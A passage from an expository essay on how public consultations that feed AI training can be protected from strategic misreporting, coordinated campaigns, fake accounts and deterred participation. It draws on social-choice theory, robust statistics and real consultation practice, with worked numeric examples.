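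The paper proves that a single participant can ruin this method by exaggerating a preference on a feature that nobody cares about. The example below uses the paper's construction with invented numbers. It has 100 ordinary participants and one strategic one.

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | Weight of each ordinary participant | Strategic participant's true weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
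| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions a certain product | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| British spelling | 0 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If everyone is honest, A is worth 9.9 in total and B only 0.01. The strategic participant wants the product mentioned, but even the largest allowed weight on that feature, 10, would add only 0.1 to B. Spelling happens to correlate with the product mention, and a weight of 10 on spelling adds 9.99 to B. B narrowly wins, and the total value to all participants falls from 9.9 to 0.01.

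Participants never state weights directly, so the method infers the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses. With a weight of 0.1, an ordinary participant picks A over B only 52% of the time, while the strategic participant picks British spelling almost every time. A reward model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons would be harder to manipulate this way, because one person supplies only about 1% of the data, however consistently they choose.

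Scaling everyone's weights to the same overall length would also stop this attack, but it wouldn't prevent all lying from working. In another of the paper's examples, one person cares only about the first of two features and another only about the second. Answer A scores ½ on both features, and answer B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. If both people report honestly, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first person claims to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. B still wins after the weights are rescaled, by 0.53 to 0.50.

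Serving the worst-off participant instead of the average doesn't solve the problem either. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a participant can then gain by appearing worse off than they are.

### The price of a strategyproof method

A strategyproof method gives nobody a reason to lie, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k participants, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Their proof treats training as an election in which the candidates are the possible answers to a single prompt, and participants may rank them in any order. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that can elect three or more candidates must always elect one particular voter's favourite. If the rule can use chance, it may also choose at random among such dictatorships and votes between two fixed candidates.

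Now suppose that each of 100 participants has a different favourite answer, which they value at 1, and that all share a second choice, which they value at almost 1. They value every other answer at almost nothing. The shared second choice has a total value of nearly 100. A dictatorship picks one participant's favourite, with a total value of about 1, even if the dictator is chosen at random. A vote between two fixed answers may leave out the shared choice when there are many possible answers.

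Real participants may be much less divided than this, so strategyproof methods may lose less than 99% of the possible welfare in practice. But any better guarantee requires restricting what people may want or what the model can do. The ordinary median avoids this limit by assuming that each person has one preferred point on a line.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose such a restriction, and a method to go with it:

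1. Estimate each person's weights from that person's own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the data cannot rule out.
3. Take the median weight for each feature separately, for every combination of weights in those ranges. This gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each possible model by its value under the least favourable median in the set, and choose the model with the highest score.

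The median removes the incentive to exaggerate. In the spelling example, the median weight on spelling is 0 whether the strategic participant reports 0 or 10. The pessimism in the last step guards against models that look good only because of estimation errors.

The available models must form a rectangle, meaning the developer can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best model then goes as far as possible in raising every feature with a positive median weight and lowering every feature with a negative median weight. Each feature is decided by a separate vote on whether to raise or lower it, so participants gain nothing on one feature by lying about another.

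Real features often conflict, and the protection can then fail. Suppose that a model can be thorough or brief but not both, and that three people give thoroughness and brevity weights of (0.6, 0.5), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.7). The medians are 0.6 and 0.7, so the model is brief. The first person would prefer a thorough one. If they report 1 instead of 0.6 for thoroughness, its median rises to 0.9 and the model is thorough.

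Even with a rectangle, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can flip the sign of a median. By lying, a person can gain at most an amount proportional to √(d/n) times a coverage factor, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons they made. Their comparisons must cover every model that a lie could produce, whereas ordinary guarantees require coverage of only the best model. Four answers to one prompt differ in at most three independent directions, so a participant who ranked answers to 20 prompts, the most in OpenAI's survey, covered at most 60 directions. With 100 features, the limit on that participant's gain is useless.

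The welfare guarantee requires even more data. One part of the bound shrinks as more people take part, but another grows as k√(d/n), where k is the number of participants, d the number of features, and n the number of comparisons each person makes. Ignoring constants, with 1,000 participants and 100 features, the second part drops below 1 only when each person makes over 100 million comparisons. The method may do much better than this bound, but the paper's main text has no experiments that test this.

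### Why the guarantee does not cover a coalition

Strategyproof means that no one person can gain by changing their data while everyone else's stays fixed. The definition does not cover two people who change theirs together. Suppose three people are deciding which of three warnings a chatbot should give. Each wants one warning and would rather not see the other two. The model can include any combination of the warnings, with each coded 1 if included and −1 if left out, so the rectangle assumption holds.

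| Participant | Weights on the three warnings | Value if all are honest | Value after 1 and 2 make a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, −1, −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1, 1.5, −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −1, −1, 1.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Total | | 1.5 | −0.5 |

With honest answers, every median is −1 and the chatbot gives no warnings. If participants 1 and 2 each pretend to want the other's warning as well, the chatbot gives both. Neither could gain by lying alone. Their deal lowers the total value from 1.5 to −0.5. This happens even though the method has the exact reported weights.

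False accounts make matters worse because one party controls several of the "individuals" that the definition treats separately. The corruption bounds cover coalitions because they limit only the total share of false comparisons, regardless of who arranged them. A consultation organiser who expects a coordinated campaign should start from those bounds and treat a strategyproof rule as protection against individuals who exaggerate on their own.

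### A written list of principles

Anthropic's 2023 exercise instead turned votes into a list of principles and trained a model on it. A false vote on a principle has an effect only if it moves a statement across the selection threshold, whereas every false comparison can slightly shift a learned reward. The organiser can therefore work out in advance how many false votes it would take to change the list. The examples below apply the exercise's agreement score and its cutoff of 0.723 to invented statements, with 70 votes from each of two fixed opinion groups.

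| People who agree in each group | Score | Fewest extra votes that change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 62 and 60 | 0.74 | 2, to remove it |
| 68 and 67 | 0.91 | 18, to remove it |
| 35 and 35 | 0.25 | 337, to add it |

Attackers can do little about statements far from the cutoff, so the organiser can concentrate audits on those close to it. But two votes are enough to remove the first statement, whereas two false comparisons among thousands would barely change a reward. Anthropic's list had room for only 95 ideas, so forcing a new one onto it would also have removed the lowest.

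The strongest argument for a list of principles is that people can read it. A reviewer can go through 95 sentences in an afternoon and question any that look out of place, but cannot do that with the parameters of a reward model. However, a list loses information, because its sentences do not record how strongly people felt or how they would settle a conflict between two principles.

An organiser can use comparisons to write or revise a text, as OpenAI did when it used rankings to revise its Model Spec. To affect the text, a campaign that distorted those rankings would have had to lead to a written rule that a reviewer would accept.

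## Telling an attack from a real minority

The methods described so far limit how far any small group, real or fake, can move a result. Suppose a consultation receives 1,000 responses to a long questionnaire, and 80 of them are the same on almost every question. They might come from deaf people who all need the same things from a chatbot, or from one person with 80 accounts.

The organiser's table can be identical whether the same answers come from false accounts or from deaf respondents. Any algorithm that uses only the table will then treat the two groups the same way, so one that removes the false accounts also removes the deaf respondents. The filter lowers the weight of people whose answers increase the spread of responses in one direction, and the answers of both attackers and close-knit minorities do this.

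Suppose a consultation receives 1,000 responses to a proposal, and the organiser cannot tell whether 80 of them come from a real minority or an attack. All 80 oppose the proposal, and 480 of the other 920 support it. Support is 48% if the 80 are real and 52.2% if they are fake. Any single figure the organiser publishes is off by at least 2.1 points in one of the two cases, and under a simple majority rule, any decision is wrong in one of them.

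Attackers can also hide by imitating a real group. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) notes that an adversary can place a false cluster very close to a real one, so that an algorithm must either merge the two or risk splitting the real one. Thirty of the 80 responses might come from deaf people and the other 50 from accounts that copied them. Deleting all 80 would discard the deaf people's views, while keeping all 80 would make their group look almost three times as large as it is.

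### What each estimator costs a minority

In another invented example, most people answer 0 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a minority answers 10.

| Share answering 10 | Mean | Trimmed mean (a tenth off each end) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 45% | 4.5 | 4.4 | 0 |

If the 30% are honest, the population's average answer is 3, and the median is three points too low. If they are false, the honest average is 0, and the mean is three points too high. Since the errors are equal, the choice between median and mean depends on which case is more likely, and the evidence for that has to come from outside the table.

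An organiser may also consider it worse to ignore a real minority than to let an attack succeed, or the reverse. With the median, three people in ten have no effect on the result, nor would 49 in a hundred. A report can avoid the problem by publishing the whole histogram, but a developer who has to give a model one rule must still choose which mistake to risk.

### Averaging moral preferences

The mean moves three tenths of the way towards a 30% minority, but that minority does not necessarily win three decisions in ten. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies this for the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Other researchers had proposed estimating how much weight each participant gives to each feature of an outcome, averaging those weights, and having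 the car pick the outcome that scores higher under the averages.

Feffer and colleagues assume two groups whose members all share the same weights. They scale each person's weights to the same overall length, so each group's view is a direction, like an arrow. If the arrows are at an angle φ, the groups disagree about φ/180 of randomly drawn pairs of outcomes. When a minority makes up a share m of the population and everyone is truthful, the averaged arrow lies at an angle ψ from the majority's, where

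tan ψ = m sin φ / (1 − m + m cos φ),

and the minority wins ψ/φ of the disputes. The table gives the results for two sizes of minority.

| Angle between the groups | Decisions in dispute | Disputes a 30% minority wins | Disputes a 10% minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 9.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 7.0% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% | 4.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% | 0.7% |

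The minority always gets less than its share, and the shortfall grows with the disagreement. When the groups are almost opposed, their arrows mostly cancel, and what remains points in the majority's direction. The car uses only the direction of the average, so a narrow majority counts as much as a wide one.

Strategic voting makes this worse. When the 30% minority is at a right angle to the majority, the majority can report a direction tilted about 25 degrees further from the minority than its true one. The average then points where the majority wants, and the minority's share of disputes falls from 26% to zero. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium, meaning a pair of fixed reports that neither group would change given the other's. With a 30% minority, an equilibrium exists if the groups are less than about 155 degrees apart, but not if they are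 further apart.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that this doesn't require anyone to organise the groups, provided each person knows the groups' sizes and where the average is heading. Few participants in a consultation would know either, so the result for truthful voters is probably more relevant. That result comes from a very simplified model. They expect the problem to persist when opinions vary within each group, but do not show how large it would be.

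The coordinate-wise median removes the incentive to exaggerate, but its result reflects none of this minority's views, even when everyone answers truthfully. When the groups are close in size, false accounts can also move the median from one group's rating to the other's, as in the earlier example of split ratings.

Randomised dictatorship, which draws one participant at random and adopts that person's preferences, is strategyproof and proportional. A 30% minority has a 30% chance of getting everything it wants. But attackers who make up 8% of the participants also have an 8% chance of dictating the result, which few organisers would accept for a widely used model.

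### Organised but sincere campaigns

A call-back audit may show that the 80 people exist and that they sent those answers because a charity asked them to. In that case they don't add to ε, but the organiser still has to decide how to count them. Baum (2024) argues in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that society's combined values cannot provide the standard for telling good influence from bad, because that standard affects the combined values. The organiser therefore has to choose a rule for counting campaign responses, preferably before any responses arrive.

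American administrative lawyers have argued over what that rule should be. ACUS, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommends in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) that agencies include identical comments in the published total and, if resources permit, report their number separately. ACUS declined to say how much the numbers should matter, and three of its senior fellows filed statements on that question.

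Nina Mendelson wrote that agencies should treat a comment as its sender's view even if a group suggested the wording. She pointed out that companies hire lawyers to draft their comments, and agencies still attribute the views to the companies. Richard Pierce took nearly the opposite position, arguing that comments that merely state support or opposition have no value for a decision and that their number does not reliably measure public opinion. Randolph May broadly agreed with Pierce.

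These views are closer than they sound. Mendelson also rejects the idea of a plebiscite, partly because commenters may not be representative, and suggests treating a large volume of comments as a reason to investigate. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a consultation is for.

If the purpose is to measure opinion, each member of the target population should count once, even if someone else wrote their words. Treating a campaign as one argument would give 600 people who used a template the weight of one person, even though 600 people who expressed the same opinion in their own letters would count in full. But adding up the supporters in an open call doesn't measure public opinion either, since the total depends on who chose to reply.

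The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reports that over 3,000 of about 11,500 responses to its consultation on copyright and AI, "just under a third", used templates. About 80 officials read the responses without using AI. Of those who used the online form, 88% wanted to require licences in all cases, and 3% chose the government's preferred option, an exception that rights holders could opt out of.

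The templates cannot explain that result. If there were 3,800 of them, all sent through the online form and all in favour of licences, about 81% of the remaining online respondents would still have favoured licences. Self-selection probably mattered more, and the UK government acknowledged that the figures partly reflected the large response from creators. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government dropped its preferred option, citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and rapid change in the field.

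If the purpose is to gather reasons, it makes sense to count a letter campaign as one argument, because extra copies of the same letter add no new ones. The senders may still provide information, as in Mendelson's example of a wheelchair user commenting on disability rules. Organisers can group the shared text and read each person's additions separately.

Many consultations have both purposes. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023) describes consultation as a way to seek facts, views and opinions. Reporting campaigns separately suits these consultations because readers can see the arguments and the numbers with and without the campaign. In the example at the start of this section, the organiser would publish both 48% and 52.2%.

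The Consultation Institute, a British body that advises on consultations, describes how the education department handled 609 identical letters from parents mobilised by a deaf children's charity. The department counted all 609 in its total and reported the letter's content once, with the number of senders. The institute also reports that the organisers of a Scottish consultation on assisted dying left 3,352 campaign emails out of their data. All of those emails came from the campaign's own address, which made it harder to treat them as coming from separate people, but leaving them out also excluded the views of any sincere opponents who had sent them.

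Separate reporting can still put campaigns at a disadvantage. Russetti, in *Campaigns and Consultations*, recounts a dispute over a European consultation on corporate governance, in which one campaign had gathered more than 120,000 signatures. Only 855 of the 472,066 responses came from outside a campaign, according to the second part of EIPA's *Campaigns and Consultations*. The Commission publishes a factual summary about eight weeks after a consultation closes, but it reserved its analysis of campaign responses for a later report, published after it adopts its proposal. The campaigners complained of a two-tier system. In December 2022 the European Ombudsman found their request fair, so future summaries should briefly describe the content of campaign responses.

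Separating the campaigns also requires a way to recognise them. The Commission's rule of thumb, which EIPA quotes, is that ten or more identical responses suggest a campaign. That is reasonable for long answers but not for a short tick-box form, where many people will independently give identical answers.

### When most responses are false

When attackers outnumber honest respondents, the honest group can look like the suspicious cluster. In the British vaping consultation, the honest share, α, was about 24% if the health department classified the responses correctly. Removing small clusters from such a table could remove the people the organiser wanted to hear from.

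List-decodable learning deals with this by returning several candidate answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be near the honest average. Charikar and colleagues show that about 1/α candidates are enough, where α is the honest share of responses. Each candidate must be supported by at least that share of the responses, and if the candidates are far apart, few responses can support more than one. With α at 24%, the list therefore has about four entries.

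*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple version of the proof for bell-shaped data. It assigns every possible response to the nearest candidate, so that each candidate has its own region. If the candidates are far enough apart, each region would contain at least half of the honest group that its candidate describes, and therefore at least α/2 of all responses. At most 2/α regions can fit, which is eight when α is 24%. Charikar and colleagues' theorem lets the organiser choose between these lengths, and its error bound is about 40% lower for a list of eight than for a list of four.

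Suppose 10,000 people and accounts answer 100 questions. The honest respondents form the smallest group, with 2,400 members, and the attackers form three groups of about 2,530, each with different opinions. The list contains each group's average answers, but nothing in the table shows which group is honest.

The guarantee is loose. If the honest responses have variance at most σ² in every direction, the best candidate can be off by a constant times

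σ√(log(2/α)/α),

which is about 3σ at α = 24%, before the constant. On a single yes/no question coded 1 and −1, that is wider than the whole scale. It can be useful over 100 questions, where accounts that always say yes are at a distance of 10 from an evenly split public. But if the honest population consists of the two camps described earlier, with a variance of 20, the bound rises to 13. The list might then contain a candidate for each camp and none near the population's average.

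A longer list can reduce the error, though the cost rises steeply. For bell-shaped data with variance 1 in every direction, Chen and colleagues prove that an error of δ requires a list whose length grows as

exp(log²(1/α)/δ²),

with an unknown constant in the exponent. If that constant is 1 and α is 24%, an error of 1 requires about eight candidates and an error of 0.5 about 3,500. The number of questions makes no difference to the length. But their algorithm needs a number of responses that grows exponentially with the length of the list, so no consultation could use it for the longer one.

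### Choosing with a small trusted sample

The organiser can pick the right candidate using a few responses known to be genuine. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, and estimate that choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log(m) verified responses. Doubling the number of candidates therefore requires only slightly more verified responses.

In the example with four groups, suppose honest responses have a variance of 1 in every direction and the candidates are at least 5 apart. To compare two candidates, the organiser draws a line between them and averages the trusted responses' positions along it. With four trusted people, that average has a standard error of 0.5. The midpoint between the candidates is at least 2.5 from the honest one, so the average would have to be off by at least five standard errors to favour the wrong candidate.

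The same four people could not answer the 100 questions accurately by themselves, because the average of their responses would typically be 5 away from the true average, as far off as a wrong candidate. The honest group's average, calculated from 2,400 responses, would be off by only about 0.2. The trusted responses are therefore used to identify the right group, and the many untrusted responses in that group make the estimate precise.

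The method works so well in the example because the attackers stay far from the honest group. If they mix with it, the organiser has only the worst-case bound of about 3, and the average of eleven trusted people would do as well over 100 questions. An organiser with several hundred trusted respondents should normally just report their answers. The method is more useful when the responses are embeddings with thousands of dimensions, because a trusted sample would then have to be much larger to give a precise average.

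The trusted people must also come from the same population as the honest respondents, and in an open call they may not. Suppose the honest respondents to a question about caution average 8 out of 10 because worried people were more likely to reply, while the whole population averages 5 and the attackers have settled on 4. A trusted sample of the population will average about 5 and so select the attackers' 4 over the honest respondents' 8. The organiser must also avoid setting α too high, because the list may then be too short to include the honest group, whereas setting it too low only makes the list longer.

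A trusted sample can also help with the cluster of 80, if the people in the sample answer the same questions. If 8% of the population holds the cluster's views, a random sample of 36 people has a 95% chance of including at least one person who does. For a group that makes up 1%, the same chance requires about 300 people. If three people in a trusted sample of 300 answer as the cluster does, the group is real, but its share of the population is probably between 0.3% and 2.9%, well below 8%. The sample doesn't show whether the extra responses came from false accounts or from real members who were unusually keen to reply. To measure opinion, the organiser would give the group the same weight in either case.

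## What fails when attackers influence who takes part

The bounds described so far take the honest responses as given. Attackers can outnumber those responses with false ones or replace a limited number of them, but most honest responses still arrive. In an open call, attackers may also know what others have sent before they act, and they may influence who replies. Knowing the other responses helps them less than one might expect, but influencing who replies is much more useful because it can change the result without adding any false responses.

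### Attackers who see the responses first

An oblivious attacker decides how to corrupt the data before the organiser draws the sample, while an adaptive attacker decides after seeing it. A campaign that sends all its letters on the opening day is close to oblivious, and a contractor with access to the database could be adaptive.

An attacker gains a lot from seeing the sample if the organiser's rule is fragile. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a test that passes only when the number of heads in a set of coin flips is a multiple of 100. In a large sample, an oblivious attacker, who can't see the flips, can barely change the chance of passing, but an adaptive attacker can count the heads and make the test pass by changing at most 50 flips.

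A percentage is much less fragile. A hundred false votes change the count by at most a hundred, whether or not the attackers saw the other votes. Blanc and colleagues prove a general version of this for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages over all the responses. Under any reasonable model of corruption, such an algorithm behaves about the same whether or not the attackers saw the other responses, and the organiser doesn't have to modify it. As far as they know, every existing algorithm with proven robustness to attackers can be written this way.

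Blanc and Valiant prove that, for all other algorithms, random subsampling removes the advantage attackers get from seeing the data. The organiser collects m responses, picks n of them at random and runs the algorithm on those. The attackers must act before the organiser picks, so they cannot tailor the corruption to the responses that the algorithm will use.

The proof must handle attacks that no oblivious attacker could reproduce with one fixed plan. Suppose the honest responses are fair coin flips and attackers may change half of them. An adaptive attacker can turn them all into heads or all into tails, whichever takes fewer changes. To produce the same mix of outcomes, an oblivious attacker has to choose at random between the plans "all heads" and "all tails". Blanc and Valiant show that after subsampling, any adaptive attack looks almost exactly like a random choice among oblivious attacks.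 An algorithm that withstands every oblivious attack also withstands a random choice among them.

The proven sample size, up to a constant factor, is

m = n⁴ × (ln c)² / a⁴,

where c is the number of forms that one submission can take after the attackers have dealt with it, and a is the largest acceptable difference in the chance of any outcome. Attackers who can only delete have c = 2, because they either keep a response or remove it. With n = 1,000 and a = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ submissions, or roughly 600,000 for every person alive. If the attackers can rewrite the answers to 100 yes/no questions, c is 2¹⁰⁰ and the figure is ten thousand times larger. An organiser who has 10,000 submissions could subsample about one of them.

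The formula gives only an upper limit on what subsampling needs, so it may be far too pessimistic, but some increase is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant show this with the task of estimating the length of a hidden list of names from random draws, based on how often a name comes up twice. With 10,000 names, 300 draws contain between four and five repeated pairs on average. An attacker who sees the draws can delete the repeats, which makes the list look far longer than it is. The number of draws needed grows with the square root of the list's length under oblivious deletion, but roughly with the length itself under adaptive deletion. A task that takes 1,000 responses under oblivious deletion can therefore take about a million under adaptive deletion. Ignoring constants, the true requirement for deletion at n = 1,000 lies between a million and five quadrillion.

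*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller gap between oblivious and adaptive attackers when they add data. The task is to test whether a set of averages is zero or differs from zero by a given distance. For suitably chosen settings, a test that needs 1,000 responses against an oblivious attacker needs about 10,000 against an adaptive one. But the paper also notes that there is no such gap for estimating the averages, which is the aim of most consultations.

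The equivalence can also fail when a response can take infinitely many forms. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a problem that can be solved with a finite sample when an oblivious attacker adds points, but not when an adaptive attacker does. The adaptive attacker adds exactly the points that a deleting attacker would have removed from a different sample. They call the problem somewhat contrived. A form with tick boxes has only finitely many possible answers. Free text has no natural limit, but its possible embeddings are also finite in number because a computer stores them with finite precision.

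An organiser who reports percentages or averages can therefore worry less about whether attackers saw the data. Keeping submissions confidential still makes sense for privacy, but Blanc and Valiant conclude that it adds little robustness.

### The corrupted share when honest people stay away

In an open call, attackers partly control ε, the share of responses that are false, though organisers usually treat it as a number to estimate. Suppose 2,000 honest people would reply and one party sends 500 false responses. ε is then 500/2,500, or 20%. If the same party also deters three quarters of the honest people, only 500 honest responses arrive and ε rises to 50%, where no estimator that uses only the answers can work. Without deterring anyone, the party would have to send 2,000 false responses to reach 50%.

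Baum lists ways people have kept others out of collective decisions, mostly from the history of elections. They include violence, advertising meant to demotivate opponents, false information about the date, and employers refusing to give staff time off to vote. Honest people also stay away when no attacker is involved. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) mentions that people with depression are more likely to leave questionnaires incomplete. A consultation on how chatbots should talk to distressed users could therefore lose many of the people it most needs to hear from.

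### A biased result without false responses

Now suppose the 2,000 people are evenly split on a proposal and nobody sends a false response, but someone deters 400 of the 1,000 opponents from responding. The organiser receives 1,000 responses in favour and 600 against, so measured support is 62.5%. ε is zero, there are no false responses to screen out, and everyone the organiser calls back will confirm that they sent their answer.

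If u is the share of would-be participants who are missing, q is the support among those who replied and s is the support among the missing, true support is

p = (1 − u)q + us.

Nobody knows s, but it lies between 0 and 1, which gives

(1 − u)q ≤ p ≤ (1 − u)q + u.

If the organiser somehow knows that at most 20% of would-be participants are missing, true support lies between 50% and 70%. The interval is as wide as the maximum missing share, and collecting more responses does not narrow it. It also covers only the 2,000 people who would have replied, and they may differ from the target population for other reasons.

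Without a limit on u, the responses show only that at least 1,000 supporters and 600 opponents exist. In a target population of a million people, support could be anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9%.

As with false submissions, an organiser can calculate how many people would have to be missing for a decision to become unsafe. The table uses the earlier example of 62% observed support.

| Threshold for adoption | Result | False share at which it becomes unsafe | Missing share at which it becomes unsafe |
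|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Adopt | 24% | 19% |
| 55% | Adopt | 16% | 11% |
| 60% | Adopt | 5% | 3% |
| 65% | Reject | 5% | 8% |
| 70% | Reject | 11% | 21% |

The two kinds of corruption can also occur together. Suppose observed support is 62.5%, ε is 10%, and up to 20% of honest would-be participants are missing. Accounting for the false submissions puts support among honest participants between 58.3% and 69.4%. Allowing for the missing people widens the range to between 46.7% and 75.6%, so majority support is no longer certain.

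Missing answers can also distort the median. If 20% are missing, the true median could lie anywhere between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the received answers, and if half are missing, it could lie anywhere in their range.

Estimating u is harder than estimating ε because a call-back audit cannot reach people who never wrote in. The number of people who opened the form and gave up gives some indication of how many lost patience with it, but doesn't measure how many never heard of the consultation or were afraid to take part.

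### Limiting each person's chance of dropping out

It may be easier to judge how likely any one person was to drop out than to count how many did. If nobody's chance of dropping out exceeds v, dropouts can change the ratio of supporters to opponents by a factor of at most 1/(1 − v) in either direction. In the example, the observed ratio is 1,000 to 600, or 1.67. If v is 20%, the true ratio is between 1.33 and 2.08, so true support is between 57% and 68%. If v is 40%, true support is between 50% and 74%. These ranges ignore sampling error.

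Statisticians call this model realisable contamination, a term from *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (2024). Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas explain that, for bell-shaped data, enough responses can make the error as small as the organiser likes, even when each person's chance of dropping out may exceed one half. This is impossible when attackers can make false submissions.

If the organiser knows that the full data would follow a bell curve with variance 1, they can work out its centre from the number of responses in the far tails. This is because dropout can thin out the responses at any point by at most the factor 1 − v. Two bell curves with slightly different centres have nearly the same height near the middle, but far enough from it their heights differ by more than any fixed factor.

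Very few responses fall there, so the required sample grows quickly as the allowed error shrinks. For one question with v at 20%, an error of 0.1 standard deviations requires a few hundred responses and an error of 0.05 requires hundreds of millions, assuming that the unknown constants are 1. For 100 questions and an error of 0.1, about 12,600 responses contain enough information in principle, but the known method for using them takes time that grows exponentially with the number of questions. Diakonikolas and colleagues give a faster algorithm and strong evidence that no fast algorithm can do much better. Under the same assumption about constants, their algorithm would need at least ten billion responses.

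A consultation can rarely use this result. Yes/no answers and ratings from 0 to 10 have no tails, so the interval of 57% to 68% does not shrink however many people reply. The organiser would also have to know the shape of the distribution of answers in advance.

The results get weaker as the assumptions are relaxed. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) compares realisable contamination with a model in which some of the data come from a different population, which is closer to deterrence combined with false submissions. Estimates of the mean improve more slowly in that model as data are added. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) points out that if dropout can depend on the answers in any way, no amount of data will in general make the estimate converge on the truth.

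### Why a filter finds no outliers

Deletion leaves only honest responses, so a filter has no false outliers to find, and the variance that it checks often falls.

In the earlier example with two equal camps and 100 correlated questions, deterring 40% of one camp moves the average answers by a distance of 1.1, slightly more than the unanimous false submissions did. Those submissions raised the variance along the line between the camps, but deterrence lowers it from about 20 to about 19, because one camp now outnumbers the other and the responses are more alike.

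Deletion can also increase the variance, for example if moderates stay away and only the firmest members of each camp reply. With 20% of people missing, the variance can rise by at most a quarter. If that were enough to trigger the filter, the filter would lower the weights of the firmest people, who are as honest as everyone else, and the moderates would still be missing.

### What bounded deletion still guarantees

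Deleting a limited share of people cannot move an average arbitrarily far if their answers are not too spread out. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, build a theory on this. They call a set of responses resilient if the average of every large subset is close to the average of the whole. When the variance is at most σ² in every direction, deleting a share u moves the average by at most

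σ√(u/(1 − u)).

With σ = 1 and u = 20%, the bound is 0.5 for any number of questions. Suppose that each of 100 yes/no questions splits honest people evenly, and that deterrence shifts every average from 0 to 0.25, the most that 20% deletion can achieve. Together, those shifts would make a distance of 2.5, which the bound rules out. They would require the same 400 people to be on the losing side of every question. When opinions on different questions are independent, hardly anyone is, so keeping people away because of their view on one question has little effect on the others. The bound applies to the whole set of averages, so the average for a single question can still shift by the full 0.25.

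The protection weakens when opinions are correlated. In the two-camp example, σ² is 20 and the bound rises to 2.2. A campaign that keeps one camp away moves many results at once, just as false submissions from that camp would.

Steinhardt and colleagues also use resilience against false submissions. The organiser looks for any large resilient subset of the received responses. This subset must overlap heavily with the honest responses, so their averages must be close. With ε at 10% and σ = 1, the error is at most 0.7. Finding such a subset may take exponential time. The error is relative to the average of the honest people who replied, so the organiser still has to add the effect of honest people who didn't reply.

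The main practical difficulty is that σ describes everyone who would have replied, while the organiser sees only those who did. If every opponent of a proposal stays away, the remaining answers are unanimous, and an organiser who put their variance of zero into the formula would conclude that deletion had no effect. The organiser therefore has to get σ, like the limit on u, from outside the table.

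### When attackers can follow a random sample

Some consultations receive more text than anyone can read. An organiser with 100,000 submissions and time to read 6,000 could pick them at random as they arrive. Bernoulli sampling keeps each submission with a fixed probability. Reservoir sampling keeps the first k submissions, then lets each later one, the i-th to arrive, replace a random kept one with probability k/i. Both methods give a fair sample of what arrived if nobody can adapt their submissions to earlier selections.

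*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) studies a sender who learns after each submission whether the organiser kept it. The submissions are numbers, and the sender makes each new one larger than every number kept so far and smaller than every number discarded. Under Bernoulli sampling, the sample always consists of the smallest numbers submitted, so its median is badly wrong. The attack works almost as well against reservoir sampling.

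The sampling is fair at every step, but the attack violates the assumption that submissions do not depend on which earlier ones the organiser kept. The attack needs very fine distinctions between numbers, because each step halves the remaining gap between those kept and those discarded. A scale from 0 to 10 allows only three or four halvings, and Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call this version of the attack theoretical.

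Their remedy is a larger sample. If the organiser wants to know the share of submissions in each of R categories, and reservoir sampling may be off by at most g in any of them, it is enough to keep

k = 2 × (ln R + ln(2/f)) / g²

submissions, where f is the acceptable chance of failure. For the shares saying yes to each of 100 questions, R is 100. With g at five percentage points and f at 5%, k is about 6,600. For every range of answers on a scale from 0 to 10, R is 66 and k is about 6,300. This holds whatever the senders know and whatever strategy they use.

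The figures are far smaller than the subsampling theorem's 5 × 10¹⁵ because the guarantee is much narrower. It requires only that the sample's shares match those of the stream, which is all most organisers need, whereas the theorem covers anything that any algorithm might do with the data.

The formula requires a finite number of categories. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that its dependence on ln R is largely unavoidable in the worst case. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) identifies exactly which infinite collections of categories also allow a sample of fixed size.

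A sample that matches the stream still contains the same share of false submissions, so if 76% of the letters are false, about 76% of the sample will be too. An organiser who counts every submission does not need the remedy, because an exact count involves no random choice for a sender to exploit.

### When early results are public

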